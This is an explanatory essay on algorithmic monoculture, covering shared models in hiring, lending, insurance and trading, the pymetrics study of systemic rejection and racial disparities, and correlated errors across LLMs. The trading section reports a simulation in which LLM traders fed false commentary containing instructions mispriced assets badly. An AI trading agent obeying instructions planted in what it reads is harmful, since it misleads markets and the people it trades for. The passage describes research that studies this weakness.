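The reason is again that an applicant's highest score decides whether they are hired. Suppose each firm independently has a 1 per cent chance of wildly overrating any given applicant. With 100 firms, 63 per cent of applicants, strong and weak alike, will be overrated by at least one firm, and those people can take most of the jobs. An average of all the scores would still separate strong applicants from weak ones, but firms do not hire on that average. The case for polyculture therefore depends on what kinds of errors recruiters make, and it is weak if one enthusiastic interviewer can get anybody hired.

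Monoculture gives strong applicants a better chance of getting their favourite job but a greater risk of getting none. Anyone whose shared score is high enough gets an offer from every firm and can choose among them, whereas under polyculture a successful applicant may have only one offer, from a firm far down their list. Hedden and Raghavan add that having several offers may help people negotiate higher pay. But a strong applicant whom the shared model underrates gets no offers, whereas under polyculture some other firm would probably have noticed them.

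Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying to many places, because an applicant gets the same score everywhere. An application to an American college can cost as much as $100. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that in the 2021–22 season, students who sent 15 or more applications through a common system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. If only some applicants can afford many applications, separate judgments give them an advantage and make colleges worse at finding the best students.

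### The same number of jobs

The best-known objection to monoculture is that anyone the shared model rates badly will be turned down everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share a model. A firm whose favourite candidates have gone elsewhere hires the next person on its list, even if every other firm has the same list.

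Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Suppose every ranking is equally likely. Under monoculture, both firms share one of six possible rankings, and C gets no job in the two that put C last, a probability of 1/3. Under polyculture, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C gets no job when the first firm ranks someone else first (four of its six rankings) and the second firm ranks the other remaining candidate above C (three of its six). That is 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, or 1/3 again.

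Monoculture can still change who misses out, and it may affect one group in particular. If every available model ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared model is sure to exclude one group completely, while separate models biased against different groups may leave every group with some jobs. If no model is that extreme, a shared model cannot exclude a whole group, but separate models might do so by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither system is clearly more dangerous in general, but add that discrimination is easier to find in one ranking than in many.

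### Sharing a better model

In a polyculture, each firm makes its own estimate, so together the firms have more information than a single ordinary model provides. Hedden and Raghavan therefore also tested an ensemble, the kind of averaged model they suggest for discouraging gaming.

They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and candidates had their own preferences among the firms. In both versions, the ensemble, which averages the firms' estimates, hired the best people, polyculture came close behind, and a single ordinary model did worst. With ten firms, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16, and every firm benefits.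 Under polyculture, each firm decides with an error of 0.5, and only the market as a whole benefits from the differences between their estimates. As in their simulation of learning, pooling the firms' information removed monoculture's disadvantage.

An ensemble this good may be impractical. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another studies their social media posts, and a central provider would have to do both. If the separate judgments come from hiring managers, the provider would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which removes much of the reason to buy a model. Firms also have little incentive to pay for a careful interview and then share the result with rivals.

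The simulation also assumes that the firms' errors are independent, as do the models of Kleinberg and Raghavan and of Peng and Garg. Hedden and Raghavan point out that recruiters tend to share prejudices, such as a preference for attractive candidates, and that companies often train their models on overlapping data. Correlated errors reduce the benefits of both polyculture and ensembles. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 if every pair was equally correlated. Ten firms would therefore gain little variety by each buying a different model of this kind instead of sharing one.

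### How much can free choice lose?

Firms may not need an ensemble to avoid the worst outcomes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the two-firm model to any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. It proves that if each firm picks the ranking that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half what it would be if a planner chose every firm's ranking to maximise that total.

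The proof starts with the total value of the people whom the firms would hire under the planner's choices. When firms choose for themselves, some of these people may be hired by other firms before their planned employers get a turn. If the people hired this way are worth at least half of the total, the market has already secured half of the value. Otherwise, more than half is still available when the planned employers' turns come, and those employers could collect at least that much by switching to the planner's rankings. If they prefer not to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

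It takes a contrived market to produce a loss of half, such as one with many firms but only two worthwhile candidates. One shared list always puts the better of the two first and ranks everyone else at random, while another reliably places both near the top. Every firm prefers the first list in the hope of hiring first, so the second worthwhile candidate is almost sure to be missed. Even here, the planner would have all the firms share a list, but it would be the second one.

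The guarantee depends on rankings being more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, which may not be true of a prejudiced ranking. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to reverse a pair as to get it right, the guarantee falls from half of the planner's total to a fifth. With no limit on the prejudice, the possible loss grows with the number of firms. The theorem also requires that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when a bad employee can cost more than they bring in, sharing a ranking can turn an overall gain into a loss.

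The theorem also leaves out price. If the shared model costs much less than a recruiter, a firm may choose it even though its own recruiter would find better people. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the shared model overlooks. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of disaster, but it holds only if looking for those candidates costs less than they are worth to the firm.

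### Loans and insurance

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the fixed-jobs argument roughly applies to lending too, because banks have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But the argument fits lending less well than hiring, because an employer with a vacancy usually needs to hire somebody, while a bank that finds too few good borrowers can buy government bonds instead. A lender that approves everyone whose chance of repayment exceeds 0.8 has no quota to fill, so its threshold does not fall when the model rejects more people.

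Suppose 1,000 people apply to five banks, and each person will take a loan from any bank that approves them. 800 of the applicants would repay and 200 would default. Each bank's model is wrong about 20 per cent of each group. As before, a good loan earns $2,000 and a default costs $8,000.

| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay and get a loan | 800 | 640 |
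| People who would default and get a loan | 134 | 40 |
| Banks' combined profit | about $520,000 | $960,000 |

The shared model shuts 160 reliable borrowers out of the market, and no other loan becomes available to them, so the objection that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring is sound here. But the banks make more money with the shared model, because under polyculture most people who would default find at least one bank that overrates them. Those people may also be better off without the loan. Banks that used separate models would probably notice their losses and become stricter, which would narrow the difference. If the banks had to lend a fixed sum, they would lower the shared threshold until they had lent it all, and Hedden and Raghavan's argument would apply again.

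An insurer can usually sell a policy to one customer without refusing another, as long as it has enough capital to cover its promises. If every insurer's model wrongly rates a house as too great a fire risk, the owner may find no cover at all. At least one insurer may accept the house if their models make different errors.

Shared models also affect what customers pay. The six underwriters who quoted between $14,000 and $30,000 for the same client worked for one company. If they worked for six competing companies, the client could shop around and pay $14,000, $6,000 less than the risk was worth. If all six companies used a model that quoted the underwriters' average, they would all charge the client $22,000. Here noise helps the customer at the insurer's expense. The company that wins the business is often the one that has most underestimated the risk, a problem economists call the winner's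 curse. Companies that know this will add a margin to their quotes.

### When everyone sells at once

In financial trading, a thousand funds can all sell the same stock on the same morning and push down its price, whereas in hiring, two firms can't employ the same person full-time. Suppose 100 traders each mistakenly buy or sell one share too many. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction, they mostly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 10 shares. If all the traders make the same mistake, the imbalance is 100 shares.

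Financial authorities have warned repeatedly about AI systems acting alike. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

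The experimental evidence is more mixed than the warnings. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025), repeats a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals with four LLMs in their place. Each trader received a private clue about whether an asset's value was high or low and could see earlier trades. The LLMs acted on their own clues in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. *Information cascades*, in which traders act on others' trades instead of their own clues, accounted for 0 to 9 per cent of the LLMs' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'.

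If anything, the LLMs paid too little attention to other traders, whose decisions contained useful information. When Hansen and Lee gave them guidance on maximising profit, they followed the crowd somewhat more often, but still reluctantly. This is good evidence that LLMs do not simply copy human panics, but much weaker evidence about monoculture, which Hansen and Lee expressly leave aside. Traders who share a model don't need to copy one another to act alike, because reading the same news is enough.

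One variation in the experiment shows how this might happen. The clues were colours, and the LLMs did well when green meant the asset was probably valuable and red meant it probably wasn't. When Hansen and Lee swapped the meanings, the LLMs made very few rational decisions. The instructions stated what the colours meant, but the models seem to have followed the usual association instead. If models from several companies have all picked up the same habit from human writing, users with different suppliers would still make the same mistake.

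Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured such similarities directly in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining trading was correlated across models, so, as with the benefits office's shared errors, adding more models averages away only the independent part. Mixing models could remove only about half the variance of this remaining trading, from about 0.021 for one model to no lower than about 0.010 for any number of models.

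More capable models were also more alike, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. If this holds up, a regulator could not solve the problem by making banks use different suppliers. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so the evidence for a general trend is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest.

Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. LLM traders saw a correct estimate of the value, and the price followed it more closely as more of them replaced random traders. Agreement makes a market work better when the shared judgment is right. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) similarly found that LLM traders mostly kept prices near their true value, with weaker bubbles than human traders usually produce, but that their final results were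 more alike than people's.

The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages said that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When only LLMs were trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline, worse than in a market of random traders. Every order by the LLMs had moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was harmless, but only 42 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did so with the false messages.

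This test was harsh because the messages included instructions for the traders, and no trader had an independent source that could have exposed the lie. Each market also contained only one family of LLMs, so the simulation cannot show whether a mixture would have done better. Different models might make the same mistake if they read the same false report, in which case using diverse sources of information would matter more than using diverse models. In a real market, an investor who realised that everyone else had been fooled could profit by buying what they were selling, which would help correct the price, but the investor would need enough money to keep buying while the price fell.

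Nobody yet knows how these effects combine in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, contrasts Hansen and Lee's result with another study in which models copied the analyst ratings they were shown. Researchers can already measure herding from trading records, but none of the surveyed studies does so for live trading by AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that no experiment has tested whether AI traders herd more when a market is under stress, which is when selling at the same time would do the most damage.

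## Do shared models reject the same people in practice?

Suppose three companies each consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If no two companies reject the same person, everybody gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20 per cent in both cases, so an auditor who checked the companies one at a time would not see the difference. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that researchers should look at all the decisions each person receives.

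### What chance alone would produce

Some people will fail everywhere even if companies decide independently. If three employers reject 40, 50 and 60 per cent of applicants, independent decisions would leave 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 per cent of people with three rejections. If 24 per cent of people actually get three rejections, that is twice the expected rate. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed this ratio as a measure of outcome homogenization:

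homogenization = share of people whom everyone rejects ÷ product of the rejection rates.

A value of 1 is what chance would produce, and a higher value means that the rejections fall on the same people.

The ratio can be high even when nobody has made a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues note that every employer can justifiably refuse to hire someone as a lawyer if that person has not passed the bar exam. If 20 employers all identified the best quarter of applicants perfectly and interviewed only them, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. If each employer picked a quarter at random, only 0.3 per cent would get none. The ratio measures how much the employers agree, and finding out whether they are all correct or share an error takes other evidence.

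Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether models built from the same parts fail the same people. On three datasets that researchers use to study fairness, training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Outcomes were more homogeneous when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained the whole model for each task.

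Toups and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They examined results from three competing systems on each of three tasks, using 11 datasets. The table shows one dataset for each task. The expected rate is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
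|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Telling positive from negative texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In many of the datasets, about half of the best system's errors were on cases that both of its competitors also got wrong, so a user who switched supplier would often have hit the same error. Newer versions of the systems did little to help these users. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on the WAIMAI texts, none of them on texts that both competitors had got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, cases that both competitors had got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors a system could have corrected but only 10 per cent of those it did correct.

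One possible explanation is that some cases are harder than others, which the independent rate does not account for. Toups and colleagues left difficulty out on purpose, because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They had no trouble labelling examples that all three systems got wrong. But people also fail on the same cases as one another. When the researchers compared models that diagnose skin disease with board-certified dermatologists, the doctors' results were even more homogeneous than the models'. Unlike the doctors' results, the models' were more homogeneous for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

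### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence about real decisions comes from hiring, where many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. In May 2023, more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied another vendor, pymetrics, which provided its records but could not veto the findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

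Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games. One game, in which they popped balloons, was meant to measure their tolerance for risk, according to *Q&A*, an interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026). For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored at least 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to read the lowest-ranked ones.

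The paper plots the rate of systemic rejection that independent decisions would produce but does not list the numbers. Raising the average rejection rate to the power of the number of applications gives a rough estimate.

| Positions applied to | Number of people | Rejected for all of them | Rough estimate if decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% |

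The estimate is a little low because it ignores that some positions rejected far more people than others, which the paper's own calculation allows for. Even so, the gap is much too large to be chance. About 21 of the 522 people (4%) were rejected all ten times, and independent decisions would probably have produced no such cases.

Those 21 people were also in a rare situation. About 84 per cent of applicants applied to only one position that used pymetrics. Most of them presumably applied for other jobs too, but the records do not cover those. "Rejected everywhere" here means everywhere that used this vendor. The employers still filled their vacancies, as Hedden and Raghavan point out about shared models in general.

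### Applying to every job at once

A person who is rejected ten times may have applied for the wrong ten jobs. Researchers usually can't find out how that person would have done elsewhere, but a fixed model produces the same output whenever someone runs it on the same data. Bommasani and colleagues therefore picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run its models on their stored game results. They got usable results for 939 people and 495 models.

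No one in the sample was rejected by every model. The least successful person got recommendations from 52 of the 495 models, or about 11 per cent. Ten models picked at random would all reject that person about a third of the time, and 25 models would all do so about 6 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tried a more realistic version, since nobody applies for 495 jobs in every industry and country. For each person, they listed the models that person had faced, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then simulated applications by drawing models at random from each person's list. It took 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The real number could be higher because two positions can use the same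 model. Getting an interview would take even more applications, since a recommendation only means that a recruiter will consider the applicant.

The simulation also addresses a selection effect in the original records. People usually stop applying once they get a job, so those who apply ten times tend to be people whom employers keep rejecting. This would raise the rate of systemic rejection among frequent applicants even if the models had nothing in common. The simulation gave each person in a random sample of all applicants the same number of applications, and the excess systemic rejection remained.

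### Why the same people fail

Differences between applicants can alone produce most of the pattern. Suppose 24 per cent of applicants have an 80 per cent chance of rejection at any position, and everyone else has a 30 per cent chance. The average is 42 per cent, as in the pymetrics records. If decisions were otherwise independent, about 10 per cent of people applying to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 2.6 per cent of people applying to ten would be rejected from all ten. The observed figures were 10 and 4 per cent.

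So the records look roughly as they would if about a quarter of applicants did badly in applications for pymetrics jobs in general. Perhaps these applicants would have made poor employees at most of the companies, in which case the models were right to agree, and good recruiters would have agreed too. Or the games might have misrepresented them, so that one error kept them out of many jobs. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct, because it has no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance at work.

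The way pymetrics collected its data makes some shared error likely. It stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, and twelve of the games were the same for every position. If someone played the games with a fever and did badly, the results would affect every application they made for most of a year, whereas the fever would affect only one application if each employer ran its own test. Letting people replay the games sooner would reduce this problem, though it would also let them practise.

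Employers' use of exactly the same model explains much less of the correlation. The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, but very few people applied to two employers with the same one. Usually, two different models judged the same game results. The correlation therefore came mainly from models that one company had built in the same way judging people on the same evidence. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says that applicants to two pymetrics clients are "getting the same score, twice", but this is true only where the clients share a model.

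Bommasani and colleagues argue that the pattern is distinctive to algorithmic hiring, based mainly on a comparison with an earlier experiment. Between 2019 and 2021, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies and recorded which applications got a reply. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9 per cent got no replies, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected from independent decisions. Among those with ten, 3.2 per cent got no replies, compared with an expected 6.4 per cent. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from those expected from independent decisions.

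This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's design favoured a finding of independence. The experiment was meant to measure discrimination, so the résumés were intended to be equally appealing apart from details such as the applicant's name, age and club memberships. Real applicants differ in ability, experience and much else. If employers all prefer stronger applicants, their decisions about real people will be correlated, but their decisions about equally strong invented people may not be. The experimenters also generally did not send an identical résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat a group of résumés as one applicant. The résumés in each group matched on the details under study but could differ in other ways.

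A fairer comparison would follow real people whose applications went to separate recruiters or to several vendors. The study doesn't include one, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, tells Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." The study shows that rejections cluster under a single vendor, but not how much of the clustering the vendor caused.

### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

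The same records contain stronger evidence of a problem, and this evidence does not depend on the independent rate. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide which hiring practices to examine more closely. A practice has an "adverse impact" on a group if that group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

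Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's applications and found no such gap, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they did this. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and when Bommasani's team did that, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.32 per cent. Those positions received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group for each of these positions, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone through.

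Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains how totals across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose a finance job and a warehouse job each attract 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. The finance model recommends 30 per cent of the Black applicants and 50 per cent of the white ones, while the warehouse model recommends 70 and 50 per cent. Across both jobs, each group has a recommendation rate of 50 per cent, although the finance model recommends Black applicants at only 0.6 times the rate of white applicants.

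In the pymetrics records, however, hundreds of positions with small gaps or none probably diluted the large gaps in the total. Cancelling out on the scale of the example was probably not the main reason. The warehouse job in the example would have an adverse impact on white applicants, but the researchers found only four such positions, against 82 with an adverse impact on Black applicants. Either way, Black applicants for those 82 positions do not benefit from fair treatment at companies where they never applied.

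The 10.62 per cent figure is cautious because it corrects for positions that fail by chance when researchers test hundreds of them. Without that correction, 17.6 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers expect the true number of affected positions to be higher, because about 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated it.

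The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and did not use names or résumés. Smith reports that Bana guesses behaviour in the games partly reflects race. Someone living near the poverty line may have learned to avoid risks that a richer person would take, and so pop balloons differently. The models also learned from each company's existing staff, who may not have been diverse. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

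Stanford HAI goes further and says that the tools "increase racial bias". The study can't show that, because nobody recorded what recruiters would have done with the same applicants. Kline and colleagues found that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of the jobs in their experiment, but they measured discrimination differently, so the two percentages are not comparable. Adverse impact is not necessarily illegal. It can start an investigation, in which the employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need.

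The finding implies that audits should test each position separately. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues say that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. An audit done that way could have passed pymetrics. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

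### LLMs that make the same mistakes

The pymetrics models were small, and one company built them all. Employers that screen résumés with LLMs can choose among many suppliers, but different LLMs often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this first on exam questions. Among 71 LLMs, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

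Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Ross and colleagues saw the same tendency among AI traders. Some of the agreement is unexplained. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a link between them.

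Kim and colleagues had 20 LLMs rate how well 60 real résumés matched 30 job descriptions. They then simulated groups of firms that all used the same job description and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list.

| How 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.3% |
| With a varied set of LLMs | about 20% |
| All with the same LLM | 75% |

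The first and last rows follow from the design. With one shared list, the same quarter of applicants gets every interview and everybody else gets none. Varying the LLM leaves out far fewer people than that, but still far more than chance would. Firms that all used models from one company, or the latest model from each of five companies, excluded only somewhat more people than firms that picked models at random.

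Twenty perfect recruiters would also exclude 75 per cent of these applicants, so the table does not show that the LLMs were wrong. To look for shared errors, the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and measured how far each LLM's ratings differed from theirs. For two typical models from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. Coming from the same company added only 0.02 to the correlation, which could be chance. The 0.65 probably exaggerates how much the models' errors overlap, because a mistake by the human rater would look like an error shared by all the models. If the rater was too generous to one résumé, for example, every model would seem too harsh on it.

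The results changed when each firm had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, successful applicants then did best, by their own preferences, when the firms shared an LLM, and applying widely mattered less. If the firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. If the firms all used the same LLM, that person was only about twice as likely.

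When all firms used the same randomly chosen LLM, they did worst at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best with the latest models, although those were more alike than a random selection. An employer that picks a worse model to be different may lose more from its inaccuracy than the market gains from the variety. The latest models in this experiment, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. If more accurate models continue to agree more, their successors will make even more similar decisions.

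### How training makes models agree

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines when in training this agreement appears. Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer usefully, a stage called post-training. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten organisations, including Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral.

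In each test, the researchers showed a model one vacancy and two invented candidates and asked which to interview. They wrote ten tests for each of 76 occupations. They changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest eight combinations of race, gender and age, and ran each version 20 times, half with the candidates in reverse order. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

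The base models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 per cent. If each model had been equally likely to prefer either candidate, independently of the other models, the figure would have been about 1 per cent.

Most of the increase seems to come from the models getting better at the task. After post-training, the candidates' skills, degrees and job titles explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3 per cent. Agreement unrelated to race, gender or age rose about four times as much as agreement in demographic bias. A base model that can barely match candidates to the vacancy will choose almost at random, which keeps exclusion low but helps neither the employer nor the best candidates.

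The test also makes exclusion more likely than it would be in a real job market. All ten models compared a given candidate with the same rival, so someone paired with a much stronger rival would lose ten times. Ten real employers would each have different applicants, and the same person might be the best applicant at one of them.

The differences between groups are harder to defend, because the researchers changed only the name and graduation year. Post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of candidates whose graduation year suggested they were 45 to 58, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who appeared to be 22 to 35. Across the eight combinations of age, race and gender, the rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older people, so older applicants can't rely on finding an employer whose LLM has the opposite bias. It didn't shift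 the models as consistently on race or gender, and they tended to prefer Black and female candidates to white and male ones.

The experiment used short profiles and models small enough to run on one graphics chip, so the exact rates may not apply to the larger models that companies can rent. But it shows that ten organisations can train their models separately and most of those models can still end up with the same prejudice. Bone and colleagues suspect that widely shared public training data contribute to this and recommend that companies develop their own data for post-training.

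### What a second vendor can change

Take someone in the group with an 80 per cent chance of rejection at any pymetrics position. If they apply to ten such positions, they have an 11 per cent chance of being rejected from all of them. If five of the ten employers switch to a vendor with a different kind of test, on which this person has a 42 per cent chance of rejection, about the same as the average applicant, the chance of ten rejections falls to 0.8⁵ × 0.42⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. But if the new vendor's test has the same blind spot and also rejects this person 80 per cent of the time, the chance stays at 11 per cent.

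LLMs from different companies often make the same mistakes about the same résumé, so switching vendors may not change who gets rejected. A sample of real work, or a fresh test for each application, would give employers evidence that the first vendor did not have. This would not help people who would be bad at the job, since a good second test should reject them too.

Employers can also check whether their own model is rejecting the right people. Bana recommends regularly letting a random subset of applicants past the first stage to see how they do. But an employer cannot see that someone it turned down was also rejected by nine other companies. Only a vendor has those records, and American regulators mostly receive totals that they cannot link to individuals. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, and legislators to consider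 giving independent researchers a right of access. They acknowledge that their own findings may make other vendors less willing than pymetrics was to share data voluntarily.

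## Is it unfair to be refused everywhere by one rule, and would a lottery be fairer?

If one vendor's models reject someone for ten jobs in a row, that person may feel badly treated, but the vendor can reply that its models treat like cases alike. This principle can mean that a decision-maker must apply the same rule to everyone, which a fixed model does perfectly. It can also mean that people who are alike in the way that matters for the decision should get the same result. A fixed model can fail at this by underrating one of two people who would do a job equally well, and it will repeat the error every time it assesses them.

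Uncertain scores make the second reading hard to satisfy. Suppose three people compete for the last place on a shortlist, and a model puts their chances of doing the job well at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.40. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second applicant is really better than the first about 39 per cent of the time. But every employer that uses this model to choose among these three people, and takes the highest score, will pick the first applicant. The second is refused every time, even though the two are nearly alike as far as anyone can tell.

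### One firm's refusal and a whole sector's

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary refusal by a single firm usually wrongs nobody. They call a refusal arbitrary when the firm's rule serves the firm's aims badly, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The manager is hurting the firm, but rejected applicants have little ground for complaint, because the firm doesn't owe it to them to pursue profit efficiently. They can complain if the firm promised to use other criteria or rejected them because of their race, but then the wrong is the broken promise or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

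A refusal matters more when a whole sector uses the same rule. Suppose a lender's model learns to refuse everyone from one college because the few graduates in its training data all happened to default. Graduates of that college can go to another lender, unless the other lenders use the same model or trained theirs on the same data. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of work or credit altogether needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not be justification enough, since its accuracy mainly benefits the firms. They therefore object to the scale of the exclusion, and recommend that firms choose at random among several good models for each decision.

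In a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan describe, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, the view that people should live under principles nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, people whom a shared model shuts out could reasonably reject its use if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion without just moving it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to randomise.

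The last condition is hard to meet, because with a fixed number of jobs someone must always go without. But people can share repeated refusals. Suppose 100 equally good people compete for 90 places in each of ten rounds. A rule that never changes gives the same ten people all 100 refusals, while a fresh draw in each round gives everyone one refusal on average. Contractualists compare the burdens on individuals instead of adding them up, so for them the draw is clearly better. The argument is weaker if those ten people would do the job worse, because employers then lose something by using the draw.

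*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of *bottlenecks*, the narrow places people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if those who fail it have almost no other way to reach them. Fishkin's extreme case, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a society that rewards only warriors and selects them with one test at the age of 16. Giving all children the same training would make the test fairer, but a child with a talent for anything else would still have no way to be rewarded for it. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck should be loosened even when the test is accurate and there are good reasons to use it.

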